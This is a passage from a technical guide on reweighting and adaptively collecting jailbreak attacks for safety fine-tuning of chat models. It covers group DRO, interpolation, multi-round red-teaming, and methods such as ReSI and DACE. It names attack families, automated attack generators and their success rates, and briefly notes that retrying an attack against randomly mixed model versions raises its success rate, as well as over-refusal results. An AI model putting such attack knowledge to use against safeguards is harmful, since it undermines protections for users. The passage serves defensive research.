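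Reweighting may help even when the group labels are imperfect. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the celebrity experiment, replacing the label for sex with a related one, for wearing lipstick, and adding four irrelevant labels, which made 64 groups instead of four. Accuracy on the worst of the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% with ordinary training. An attack taxonomy that only roughly matches the model's weaknesses could likewise bring much of the benefit.

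In *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, Shen, Lin and Wang (2026) study a form of group DRO that penalizes moving the class weights away from equal. The usual way to tune the penalty's strength is to train one model per candidate value and keep the one with the lowest worst-group loss on validation data. Their method instead uses the validation loss to adjust the strength during a single training run.

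Another version of the method, for data without group labels, learns to predict the groups. In a test on detecting toxic online comments, it used group labels for just 3% of the validation set. Worst-group accuracy was 68.2%, compared with 36.8% for ordinary training, although average accuracy fell from 91.3% to 83.6%. An older method that trained its group predictor separately reached only 16.1% on the worst group. The few labelled examples seem to have been most useful for checking how well the final model performed on each group, so a team with a limited labelling budget should probably label its validation attacks first.

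## When reweighting has no effect or does harm

A class weight multiplies the loss on that class's examples, so it has little effect once that loss is near zero. Large neural networks can often reach near-zero loss on every training example, which is known as interpolation. Multiplying the loss on multi-turn conversations by ten then changes almost nothing.

Interpolation also makes the average and worst-class objectives agree. If the loss can't go below zero and class $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the training set, then

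$$\max_k L_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{\min_k p_k} \sum_k p_k L_k$$

If the average training loss is 0.001 on the dataset of 4,500 paraphrases, 4,500 role-play prompts and 1,000 multi-turn conversations, no class can have a training loss above 0.01. A model trained to minimize the average loss is then also close to the lowest possible worst-class training loss, so group DRO can reduce that loss very little.

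The model may still do much worse on new multi-turn conversations than on new paraphrases. That difference comes from the generalization gap, which neither training objective includes, so neither directly reduces it.

### Why the weights wear off

In classification the loss gets close to zero without reaching it, so one might expect the weights to keep some influence. A linear classifier shows why they lose it. Let $z$ be the classifier's score for an example, counted as positive when it favours the correct label. The logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$, which is about $e^{-z}$ when $z$ is large. With a weight $w$ it becomes

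$$w\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z - \log w)}$$

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as lowering the score by $\log 256$, or about 5.5. If the data are separable, meaning that some boundary separates the two labels perfectly, training can always reduce the loss further by scaling up all the scores. A reduction of 5.5 matters a lot when scores are around 10, but hardly at all once they have grown to around 1,000.

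Suppose a harmless request sits at position 0 on a line, an attack sits at position 1, and a classifier puts a boundary between them. The slope is how fast the classifier's score changes along the line. Without weights, the best boundary is at 0.5. If the attack has a weight of 256, the best boundary is at 0.36 when the slope is 20, at 0.47 when it is 100 and at 0.497 when it is 1,000. As training makes the slope steeper, the boundary moves back toward the middle.

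The middle is the maximum-margin separator, the boundary farthest from the nearest example on either side. On separable data, gradient descent tends toward this boundary whatever the positive weights are. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) explains that an example with a weight of 3 is equivalent to three copies of it, and copies in the same place don't change which boundary is farthest from the data. A new attack in a different place can change it, which is another reason to use the budget for new examples instead of heavier weights.

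The drift is slow, however, because the gradient shrinks along with the loss. The slope grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of training steps.

### Networks that ignore their weights

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether ordinary neural networks behave the same way. They trained image classifiers on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs for 1,000 passes through the data (epochs), with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. By the end, that number had no clear relation to the weights.

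The models also largely agreed about individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of models that had the same weights but different random seeds. The 82% is slightly inflated because each of those models' labels was a majority vote over nine runs. Still, changing the weights by a factor of thousands apparently affected the labels no more than changing the random seed.

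Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognize paraphrases. With the most extreme weights, the predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. In the image experiments, an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, preserved some of the weights' effect by keeping the scores from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and doesn't limit the scores, didn't preserve the effect.

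The L2 remedy isn't reliable. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of these experiments and again found that the weights lost their effect, but an L2 penalty did not restore it when one class had far fewer examples than the other. Byrd and Lipton also object that, even where the penalty works, the effect of a weight depends on the penalty's strength, which has no obvious connection to how much a class should count.

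Later in 2019, Sagawa and colleagues showed that group DRO has the same weakness. They trained models on photographs of birds, photographs of celebrities, and pairs of sentences, using either the average objective or group DRO. The table gives accuracy on the worst group of test examples, with the average objective first in each pair of results.

| Training | Birds | Celebrities | Sentence pairs |
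|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, until the model fits the data | 60.0% / 76.9% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% / 84.6% | 37.8% / 86.7% | No benefit |
| Stopped early | 6.7% / 86.0% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

With standard training, every model reached at least 99% accuracy on its worst group of training examples, and group DRO did no better than the average objective on new celebrity photographs. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, the models couldn't fit all the training examples, so fitting one group better meant fitting another worse. Accuracy on the rare group's training photographs was then only 14.2% with the average objective, compared with 85.1% with group DRO.

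Early stopping therefore does not always help weak classes. With the average objective, it lowered worst-group accuracy on the celebrity photographs from 41.1% to 25.0%. Early stopping helps because it makes the choice of objective matter, so a team that stops early should also decide which objective to use.

The simple argument fits the bird photographs less well. Both models classified every training image correctly, yet the group DRO model was 17 points more accurate on the worst group. Models with perfect training accuracy can evidently still differ, because training can take them to different solutions or stop before the reweighting has lost all its effect.

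### From fixed weights to changing weights

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result, which covers any method that repeatedly minimizes a weighted average of the training losses, even if the weights change during training. This includes fixed class weights, group DRO and most other forms of DRO. ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training on the average loss.

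The proof starts with a linear model that has more parameters than examples and a squared-error loss. With three parameters and two training inputs, $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, updates can change the first two parameters but never the third. Only one setting of the first two fits both examples, so the example weights can change how quickly training reaches that setting but not the setting itself. In general, every update is a weighted sum of the training inputs, and if the inputs are linearly independent, only one solution reachable this way fits all the examples.

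Zhai and colleagues extend the result to extremely wide neural networks, which a linear model approximates well because their parameters move so little in training. They also show that a weak L2 penalty doesn't help. If the training loss still falls below $\varepsilon$, the reweighted model's predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The penalty makes a real difference only if it is strong enough that the model fits its training data noticeably worse.

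The assumptions limit how far this applies to a chat model. Training has to continue until the loss is practically zero. The results for wide networks without a penalty also require each example's weight to settle at a fixed value above zero, so they don't cover a method that eventually gives some examples no weight. For classification with logistic loss, Zhai and colleagues have no result for wide networks without a penalty, because the parameters grow without limit and the linear approximation no longer holds. Ordinary networks may also learn in ways that extremely wide ones don't.

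Zhai and colleagues conclude that the final model depends on the training examples and the starting point, not on the weights, so they recommend more data or a better pretrained model. They are also sceptical of early stopping, citing benchmarks on real applications where reweighting with early stopping did not clearly beat ordinary training.

### A loss that keeps its weights

Wang and colleagues trace the failure to the shape of the loss instead of the size of the model. Logistic loss falls exponentially as the score grows, which is why a large weight amounts to only a small, fixed handicap. They replace it with a loss that falls more slowly once the score $z$ passes a threshold $\beta$:

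$$\ell(z) = \frac{1}{\left[z-(\beta-1)\right]^{\alpha}} \quad \text{for } z \ge \beta$$

With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both equal to 1, this is $1/z$. In the example with one harmless request and one attack, a weight of 256 now puts the best boundary at 0.06 for any slope above 17. A steeper slope divides both losses by the same factor, so their balance stays the same. Wang and colleagues prove that on separable data, a linear classifier trained with this loss converges to a boundary that depends on the weights.

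The best weights may be much larger than the usual correction for imbalance. Wang and colleagues analyse data in which one label is $\tau$ times as common as the other in training but equally common in testing. The usual correction weights the rare label by $\tau$, but their proof of a low error rate requires a weight of about $\tau^3$, which is 1,000 for a ten-to-one imbalance. In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier is wrong on at least an eighth of test examples when the imbalance is severe enough.

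They then trained image classifiers past the point of perfect training accuracy. With class weights, classifiers trained with the new loss were up to 9% more accurate on test images than those trained with cross-entropy. Stopping early improved accuracy with both losses and narrowed the difference on one of the two datasets. Discarding examples from the common classes was also a strong alternative.

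This result shows that weights can still be useful when a model interpolates its training data, but the experiments don't include language models. The loss above is defined for two labels, while a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands. A developer would have to adapt the loss and check that the model still writes well, which is a larger change than stopping training earlier.

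### Short fine-tuning runs

Safety training often runs for a few epochs, and it often uses low-rank adapters (LoRA), which train a small set of added parameters and leave the original model unchanged. Both make interpolation less likely, but neither rules it out.

Adapters still have plenty of capacity. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on four commercial datasets, using 5,000 examples for one epoch. LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement in validation loss while training 3.1% to 12.6% of the parameters. In an eight-billion-parameter model, 3.1% is about 250 million parameters, or about 50,000 per training example.

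Adapters memorize training data when it is repeated enough. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports substantial memorization after 20 epochs of LoRA training. In *How LoRA Remembers?* (2026), adapters trained to convergence memorized text that was mostly coherent more easily than text that was less coherent, so a model might memorize paraphrases sooner than optimized suffixes.

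LoRA appears to memorize less than full fine-tuning does. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, found a significant reduction. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that full fine-tuning of a three-billion-parameter model began to overfit after several hundred steps, and attributes LoRA's resistance to its restricted updates.

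The number of epochs probably matters more than the choice of adapter. O'Neill and colleagues found that validation loss got worse after about two epochs, and that adding new examples barely changed this limit. Stopping there is much closer to the early-stopping experiments of Sagawa and colleagues than to the 1,000 epochs of Byrd and Lipton, so class weights should still have an effect.

Reweighting may also have little effect if every attack has the same short refusal as its target, because the loss can then get close to zero on every class even in a short run. Varied safe answers keep the loss higher for longer. The cut-offs that Xhonneux and colleagues put on their loss can also make weights useless, because a class past its cut-off contributes almost nothing whatever its weight.

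Fresh attacks weaken the interpolation argument further. If the team generates each attack against the current model and trains on it once, the loss just before that update is a loss on a new example. A low loss then means the model resists new attacks from the same generator. The argument applies most strongly to a fixed set of attacks that the model sees many times.

### Evidence from language models

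Recent fine-tuning experiments suggest that weights do have an effect in short runs, but not always a useful one. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with LoRA for three epochs to label sentences from messages between patients and clinicians, and switched reweighting on after the first epoch. The sentences fell into nine categories, which ranged from 26 to 930 annotations.

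Standard group DRO lowered the three smaller models' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100, by 1.91 points for the categories and 1.64 for their subcategories. Fodeh and colleagues blame noisy estimates of each group's loss and the reduced weight on easier groups, which the model can still learn from. The batches held only three examples per device, too few to estimate the losses for nine categories well.

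Their own method smooths each group's loss over time and gives any group that is harder than the others a multiplier above 1, up to a fixed ceiling. The rest stay at 1. An easier group can still lose some of its share of training, because the method divides the weighted loss by the sum of the multipliers, but it never drops out. The method improved the scores of all four Llama models, with average F1 1.08 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. It changes several things at once, so the gain doesn't show which of them are needed.

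In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose 2.5% of the fine-tuning data using influence functions, which estimate how a small change in an example's weight would alter the model's behaviour. They then doubled the weight of those examples, deleted them, or kept the prompts and rewrote the answers. On four models, reweighting and deletion had inconsistent effects on how often the model declined to answer unanswerable questions, sometimes in the opposite direction to the prediction. Rewriting the answers had a much stronger and more predictable effect.

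The experiment was repeated with safety refusals on one seven-billion-parameter model. The table shows results for the examples that should have helped most; higher scores are better.

| Change to the selected examples | Harmful jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Double weight | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
| Deletion | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.472 |
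| Answers rewritten as refusals | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| Answers rewritten to comply | 0.334 | 0.416 | 0.252 |

Luo and colleagues interpret the drop in the XSTest score after the refusals as over-refusal. That may not be the full explanation, because rewriting the answers to comply lowered the score by the same amount.

Doubling the weight of 2.5% of the data raises its share of the total to only 4.9%, so this is a weak test of reweighting whole classes, where a share might go from 10% to 50%. Luo and colleagues tried other weights in the main experiment and found no consistent relation between weight and effect. A team whose weak class doesn't respond to a higher weight should therefore check the answers in its training examples, because giving a vague or badly written refusal more weight only trains the model harder to produce it.

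### Telling the failures apart

A team can tell which problem it has by recording each class's loss on training attacks and on held-out attacks at several points during training.

| Training loss | Held-out loss | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model hasn't learned the class | More weight, after checking the labels |
| Near zero | High | The model has memorized its examples | New and more varied examples, or fewer epochs |
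| High | Low | The training set may contain errors | Correct or remove the hardest examples |
| Near zero | Low | None | Use the budget elsewhere |

The held-out attacks must come from different original attacks than the training set does. If a model has trained on 900 rewrites of one jailbreak, testing it on another 100 rewrites of the same jailbreak will make memorization look like robustness. Both sets should also have the same kind of answers, since short refusals have a lower loss than long ones.

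Byrd and Lipton note that the loss on new examples can start to rise while the number of errors is still falling, because the model becomes very confident in its few remaining mistakes. Loss alone can therefore mislead, so the team should also measure the held-out attack success rate.

A direct test of the weights is to train once with them and twice without, changing the random seed for the second unweighted run. If the weights change each attack class's success rate no more than the seed does, they have no useful effect.

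### Errors that look like hard examples

An attack generator may rewrite a harmful request so heavily that it becomes harmless, while the training set still labels refusal as correct. Like other mislabelled examples, this one has a high loss when the model handles it correctly, so loss-based weights push the model to refuse a harmless request.

A few such errors can dominate training. If 2% of examples are wrong and have a loss of 4, while the others have a loss of 0.2, log-sum-exp weights give the errors 48% of the total weight at a temperature of 1 and 5% at a temperature of 4. A higher temperature limits the damage but also reduces the emphasis on attacks that really are hard.

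Interpolation doesn't solve this. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels in each class, their networks could still fit the training data, including the wrong labels, and the weights again had little effect.

One remedy is to remove suspicious examples before calculating any weights. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) separates the two steps when selecting fine-tuning data for language models. An older method that chose examples and weights together was unstable, and on a multilingual question-answering test it did worse than methods that selected examples without weighting them. A team that filters on loss alone may discard rare attacks along with the errors, as described earlier.

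Another remedy uses a small set of examples with trusted labels. *DataFlex* (2026) describes an earlier method that lowers the weight of a training example when the change it would make to the model conflicts with the change that would improve performance on the trusted set. The trusted set has to include attacks from the hard classes, or the method may treat those attacks as errors too. A precaution that takes less work is to have a person read the hundred highest-weighted examples before the main run.

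### Tiny classes and hidden ones

If the model has memorized a class of 50 examples, group DRO gives that class too little weight, because its training loss is low. Fixed weights give it too much, because they stay high and the model keeps training on the same 50 examples. Sagawa and colleagues suspect this is why balanced sampling failed on the sentence pairs, where it seemed to overemphasize the rare group at the expense of the others.

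The size correction described earlier raises the weight of small classes under group DRO, but it can't add information to their examples. Calculating the weights from held-out losses would at least give more weight to the classes that fail on new attacks. If the model has stopped generalizing from a small class's examples, though, a higher weight will mostly make it memorize them more.

Discarding examples from large classes can work where weights don't, because it changes the data the model has to fit. Byrd and Lipton found that the balance of examples clearly affected their networks' predictions, while weights meant to correct an imbalance did not. But discarding examples wastes a lot of money when a team has paid for every attack. Cutting the earlier dataset to 1,000 examples per class would discard 70% of it.

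A class with a low average attack success rate can also contain a subclass with a high one. Suppose 90% of translated attacks use languages in which they succeed 2% of the time, and 10% use a language in which they succeed 60% of the time. The overall success rate is 7.8%, so a worst-class objective would prioritize any other class at 10%. If it did raise the weight on translated attacks, 90% of the extra weight would go to attacks that the model already resists.

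On the celebrity photographs, the standard models had an average test accuracy of 94.8% but only 41.1% on the worst group. Blond men made up just 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. Sagawa and colleagues could correct the gap because they had labels for both hair colour and sex.

A team can look for hidden subclasses by splitting each class by another attribute, such as language or topic, or by grouping its attacks by how often they currently succeed. High-loss examples that share a language or a trick probably form a hidden subclass, while those with nothing in common are more likely to be errors, but someone still has to read them to be sure.

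### Weights that collapse onto a few groups

Exponential weights can turn a small difference in loss into a large difference in weight. If one class's loss stays 0.2 above another's for 50 rounds, group DRO with a step size of 0.5 gives it $e^{0.5 \times 0.2 \times 50}$, or about 148, times the weight. A class that can't improve keeps its high loss and its high weight, even though the extra training doesn't help it. Noise makes this worse when a class appears in few batches, because a few unlucky examples can make it look hard.

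Panaganti and colleagues saw weights collapse in this way during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and learns from which of its answers are correct. They trained on a set of mathematics problems and measured accuracy on the worst group, allowing one attempt per problem:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Groups with substantial weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 33.9% | Not applicable |
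| Group DRO with fixed classes | 37.7% | About 12 |
| Group DRO with smoothed mean losses | 39.6% | About 24 |

After smoothing each group's mean loss, the corrected method clips the smoothed losses to a range, which limits the ratio between any two weights. It also divides a small part of the total weight equally among the groups. For example, if a tenth of the weight is divided equally among five attack classes, each class gets at least 2%.

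Even the collapsing version beat ordinary training by 3.8 points, and the correction added another 1.9. Panaganti and colleagues call this a toy study and don't report how much the results vary between runs, so the smaller difference could partly be noise. A team can watch for collapse by calculating the effective number of classes from the entropy of the weights. If there are ten classes and the effective number falls to two, the other eight are getting very little training.

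Weights can also have no effect in reinforcement learning when all the sampled answers to a problem earn the same reward. The algorithm in this study samples four answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the average of the four. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every difference is zero, and no weight can change that. In safety training, an attack that succeeds 5% of the time would draw four safe answers on 81% of requests, assuming independent attempts. Those requests would teach the model almost nothing about that attack, however high its weight.

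More attempts per request make a mixed set of answers more likely. With 16 attempts, only 44% of requests would draw all safe answers. Panaganti and colleagues tested a version of this idea, moving attempts from easy groups to harder ones, where answers varied more, while keeping the average at four per problem. The share of problems solved within eight attempts rose by an average of 10.1% relative to the baseline, about as much as with their reweighting method. For an attack that rarely succeeds, giving it more of the attempts may help more than raising its weight.

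## Deciding what to collect over several rounds of attack generation

A team that generates its own attacks doesn't have to fix its allocation before training starts. It can spend part of the budget, test the updated model on every class and then decide what to generate next. Unlike reweighting, this adds new examples. The basic loop has four steps:

1. Generate a few fresh attacks of every class and measure how often they succeed against the current model.
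2. Give a larger share of the next batch to the classes with the highest rates.
3. Generate that batch, add it to the training set and update the model.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

In the simplest version, the team generates the whole batch from the worst class. A smoother version updates the class shares with group DRO's exponential rule, but here the shares determine what the team generates.

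The tests can use much of the budget. With five classes and 150 test attacks per class, five rounds take 3,750 attacks, over a third of a budget of 10,000. The team can add each round's test attacks to the training set afterwards, as long as the next round's tests use new ones.

### Classes that look safe by chance

Always collecting from the class with the highest measured ASR can miss another class that the model is weak against. Suppose a class has a true ASR of 20% and the team tests it with 20 attacks. There is a 7% chance that at most one succeeds, and the class would then look fairly safe. If the team generates no more attacks of that class, it never finds the mistake. The opposite mistake corrects itself, because a class that looks worse than it is gets more attacks and therefore a better estimate.

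Accurate estimates also go out of date. Markasserithodi and colleagues found that the defense against translations weakened slightly after training on rewrites. A team that had stopped testing translations would have missed this change.

The team therefore has to explore by spending some of its budget on classes that currently look safe. It can guarantee every class a minimum share, or add a bonus that grows while a class goes unsampled, as Zang and colleagues do. Thompson sampling instead makes the amount of exploration depend on the uncertainty. It draws a random success rate for each class from the values that are plausible given the data, and the team collects from the class with the highest draw.

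For example, suppose 6 of 40 attacks from class A have succeeded and none of 5 from class B. If all success rates were equally likely beforehand, Thompson sampling picks B 36% of the time. If 40 attacks from B had all failed, Thompson sampling would pick it only 0.6% of the time.

### What adaptive collection can save

Theorists study this problem under the name multi-distribution learning. The learner can request examples from any of $k$ classes and wants a model $\hat h$ whose worst-class loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible:

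$$\max_{i \le k} L_i(\hat h) \;\le\; \min_{h}\max_{i \le k} L_i(h) + \varepsilon$$

The minimum is over all models $h$ in some family, and $d$ measures how complex that family is. For classifiers with two labels, $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Straight-line boundaries in a plane have $d = 3$, because a line can split three well-placed points in every way but can't do this for any four.

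If the learner samples each class separately, it needs about $dk/\varepsilon^2$ examples. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, prove that an adaptive learner needs only about

$$\frac{d+k}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The two terms are the numbers of examples needed for learning and for testing. Learning a good model for a given mix of classes takes about $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples. Testing one model on one class takes only about $1/\varepsilon^2$, however complex the model family is, so testing it on all $k$ classes takes about $k/\varepsilon^2$. Separate sampling needs more examples because it collects enough from each class to test every model in the family, including those that training would never produce.

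With $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formulas give:

| Classes | Adaptive | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 101,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 550 | 155,000 | 55,000,000 |

These figures omit constants and logarithms, so only their rough ratios are meaningful. With ten classes, adaptive sampling needs about a tenth as many examples. In general, it reduces the number of examples needed by a factor between $\min(d,k)/2$ and $\min(d,k)$. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples both requirements.

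The simple loop doesn't achieve this saving if it discards old examples. Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, explains that earlier methods needed about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds with $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ fresh examples in each. For ten classes, that is about 10 million examples, ten times as many as separate sampling. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues solve the problem by reusing examples across rounds. Peng keeps the class losses closer together, so fewer rounds are needed, but the algorithm takes an impractical amount of computation. Both results nearly match the lower bound on the number of examples any method needs.

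The numbers don't carry over to a chat model, whose VC dimension can't be calculated but would be enormous. The more useful lesson is that adding a class can take only about as much data as testing the model on it, which is less than learning it from scratch would take. A team should also keep the attacks from earlier rounds.

### One model or a random mixture

The adaptive guarantee applies to a random mixture of models. The system picks one model at random for each input, and the bound covers the average loss over those picks. Mixing can help. In the earlier example, models 1 and 2 each have a loss of 0 on one class and 1 on the other. Picking between them at random gives an average loss of 0.5 on both classes, which is lower than the best single model's 0.6.

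Zhang, Zhan and colleagues construct hard cases in which a learner that must return one model from the family needs about $dk/\varepsilon^2$ examples, and so loses its advantage over separate sampling.

A company could deploy a mixture by keeping several versions of its chatbot and sending each request to a random one. Attackers can exploit this by repeating an attack. If the attack always works on one of two versions and never on the other, it succeeds 50% of the time on the first attempt and 97% of the time within five. Tying each account to one version would stop these retries, but half of all accounts would be permanently vulnerable to the attack, and an attacker could open several accounts.

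Most teams will deploy one model, and the mixture guarantee doesn't apply to a single model. A team can test the models from all its rounds on held-out attacks and release the one with the lowest worst-class ASR. This may work well, since the hard cases in the proof are artificial. But a mixture can be good even if none of its members is, as with models 1 and 2, which each fail completely on one class.

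### A few large rounds or many small ones

The algorithm of Zhang, Zhan and colleagues uses on the order of $\log(k)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, or about 230 for $k = 10$ classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. That many rounds would be impractical for red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a model to find its weaknesses, if the language model had to be retrained after each one.

Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, calculate how many examples a learner needs when it can have only $r$ rounds. Their most complete result is for the realizable case, in which some model in the family makes no errors on any class. The requirement is then roughly

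$$\frac{d\,k^{\Theta(1/r)}}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\Theta(1/r)$ stands for a constant multiple of $1/r$. Their algorithm achieves an exponent of $2/r$, with a further $k/\varepsilon$ examples for testing, and they prove that the exponent can't go below $1/r$. A refined version needs about $d\sqrt{k}/\varepsilon$ examples in three rounds, compared with $dk/\varepsilon$ in a single round. For ten classes the factor multiplying $d/\varepsilon$ falls from 10 to about 3, and for 100 classes it falls from 100 to 10. About $\log k$ rounds are enough to come close to the fully adaptive requirement.

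A case from their proof shows where the saving comes from. Suppose there are 100 classes, and training on one doesn't help the model with any other. Eighty-nine classes need 10 examples each, ten need 100 each, and one needs 1,000. The team doesn't know which is which, and it can't tell whether a class needs 100 examples or 1,000 until it has collected 100 of them.

| Plan | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total examples |
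|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 1,000 from each of 100 classes | | | 100,000 |
| Two rounds | 100 from each of 100 classes | 1,000 from the last class | | 11,000 |
| Three rounds | 10 from each of 100 classes | 100 from each of 11 classes | 1,000 from the last class | 3,100 |

A fourth round could save almost nothing, because even a team that knew every class's difficulty would need 2,890 examples. This favours a few large red-teaming rounds over many small ones, as long as the first collects relatively few examples of every class and the later ones collect more from the classes that remain.

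One reason for caution is that attack data with labelling errors doesn't fit the realizable case. When even the best model makes some errors, Haghtalab and colleagues can learn from the optimal number of examples in about $\sqrt{k}$ rounds, ignoring logarithms, and they give evidence that using far fewer rounds would take fundamentally new techniques. Another reason is that the theory treats early and late examples as equally useful, whereas attacks on a language model go stale as the model changes. *MIXAT*'s comparison of static and fresh attacks illustrates this staleness, which is an argument for smaller rounds.

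The algorithm in the realizable result trains one model per round and takes a majority vote among them, so it doesn't produce a single model either. A chatbot could use such a vote to decide whether to refuse, but it would have to run every model on every request.

### ReSI: choosing sources with small pilots

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a few large rounds of attack generation. Its three automated attack generators, or sources, are DARWIN, which discovers and combines attack strategies; JailbreakSkill, which draws on a library of reusable techniques; and MAGIC, which trains an attacker model against a defender. A source is broader than an attack class because one generator can produce many kinds of jailbreak.

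In each round, every source attacks the current model using the whole training pool of harmful requests. Each source $a$ has a selection fraction $\alpha_a$ between 0 and 1, which is the share of its successful attacks that go into training. By default, ReSI chooses the fractions as follows:

1. It trains a separate copy of the model on 512 successful attacks from each source, once with each available training method, and measures how far the ASR falls on 128 held-out requests.
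2. It retrains one copy that improved only a little on up to 2,048 attacks, if its source has more to offer.
3. It takes the two best combinations of source and method and trains on all of the source's successful attacks. If the improvement is small, it can add a second source.
4. It accepts the model with the largest fall in ASR among those that stay within limits on lost capability and over-refusal.

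Equal pilots make the sources comparable, but they can undervalue a source that has many more attacks than the others. *Safin-1.5* (Safin Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026), which applies ReSI to another model, gives this reason for its second step.

The share of harmless requests answered and the instruction-following score may each fall by at most three percentage points. ReSI compares every candidate with the original model rather than the previous round's model, because a loss of three points per round could otherwise add up to nine over three rounds. The default check for over-refusal uses 50 harmless requests, so one extra refusal lowers the share answered by two points and two exceed the limit.

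The table shows each model before and after ReSI. H-CoT attacks interfere with a model's written reasoning, and X-Teaming adapts its approach over several turns. Neither was among the training sources.

| Model | WildJailbreak ASR | H-CoT ASR | X-Teaming ASR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 11.1% → 0.5% | 72% → 4% | 80.5% → 17.0% | 96.0% → 98.8% |
| Ministral | 85.2% → 2.6% | 98% → 18% | 100% → 27.7% | 96.0% → 93.2% |
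| DeepSeek | 35.2% → 0.7% | 100% → 0% | 98.7% → 37.7% | 96.4% → 98.4% |
| Safin | 2.1% → 0.4% | 82% → 6% | 64.8% → 43.4% | 88.4% → 85.6% |

The X-Teaming results are the strongest evidence of robustness to new attacks. ReSI used some of the H-CoT attacks and harmless requests to choose between models, so the results in those two columns are less independent. Ministral's score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 71.2% to 66.2%, which the limits did not prevent because they cover instruction following but not scientific reasoning.

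Zheng and colleagues don't compare ReSI's choice of sources with an even split of the same number of examples, so no ablation isolates the effect of the allocation. They do compare ReSI with two existing methods, but those differ from it in both training method and training data. MAGIC's own training procedure matched ReSI on X-Teaming for Qwen, though the MAGIC-trained model answered only 92.0% of harmless requests. In *Safin-1.5*, ReSI and the other existing method, A3, both reduced the H-CoT ASR to 14% from the same starting model. ReSI's main advantage over A3 was in instruction following, which ReSI's limits protect directly. The ReSI model scored 87.1%, compared with 72.5% for A3.

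The one-off pilot estimates are also noisy. In a recorded run with Qwen, the JailbreakSkill pilot had an H-CoT ASR of 16%, against 30% for two alternatives. On 50 requests, that is a difference of seven successes, which could be chance. When ReSI expanded the JailbreakSkill training set from 1,022 to 4,092 examples, the ASR rose to 26%, which the pilot clearly didn't predict. The mix of examples and the number of updates also changed, so the larger set may not have caused the increase. A further stage of reinforcement learning then lowered the ASR to 4%.

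ReSI accepted eight rounds across the four models. Five used one generator, one combined two, and two used only prompts from the original dataset. ReSI therefore mostly chose a single source for each round rather than dividing the budget among several. It doesn't reduce attack generation, because every source attacks the whole pool before the pilots begin. A team with limited generation compute would have to run the pilots first, then generate the remaining attacks only from the sources it selects.

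### DACE: spreading attacks and replaying old ones

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses smaller and more frequent rounds. It trains an attacker model and a defender model against each other, switching between them every 15 steps. In this kind of training, the attacker can end up repeating a few tricks that work, and the defender can lose its resistance to earlier ones.

To keep the attacker varied, DACE sorts attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles, such as role-play or slang. It stores successful attacks in an archive and gives the attacker a bonus for filling the emptier cells of the grid. If $p$ is the distribution of archived attacks over the 120 cells and $H$ is its entropy, the bonus for a new attack $x$ is

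$$R(x) = \max\left(0,\; \frac{H(p_{+x}) - H(p)}{\max_b \left[H(p_{+b}) - H(p)\right]}\right)$$

where $p_{+x}$ is the distribution after adding $x$, and $p_{+b}$ is the distribution after adding an attack in cell $b$. (The full formula has a tiny extra constant to avoid division by zero.) Suppose a grid has three cells, with 50, 30 and 20 archived attacks. A new attack earns 1 in the smallest cell, 0.29 in the middle one and nothing in the largest. DACE halves the bonus if the attack fails. Because the attacker also earns a reward for succeeding, its attacks lean towards the defender's weaknesses while still covering the grid.

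To prevent forgetting, DACE combines 64 new attacks with 32 from the archive in each defender batch. It picks the old ones by Thompson sampling, using counts of each attack's past successes and failures. It multiplies these counts by 0.9 at the start of every round, so old results gradually lose their influence and attacks become due for another test. With the larger batches, the models generate about 25% more responses in each round.

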